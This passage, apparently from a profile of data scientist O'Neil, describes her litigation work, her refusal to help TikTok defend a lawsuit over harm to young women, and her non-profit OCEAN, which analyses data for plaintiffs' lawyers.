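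Much of O'Neil's work now comes from lawsuits, including cases brought by state attorneys general. She says she turned down TikTok three times when it wanted her help defending a lawsuit over harm to young women, and then set up a non-profit, OCEAN, to analyse data for lawyers on the other side. The people OCEAN helps usually can't afford her fees. She says lawyers readily accept the free work, but it is hard to get foundations to pay for it.
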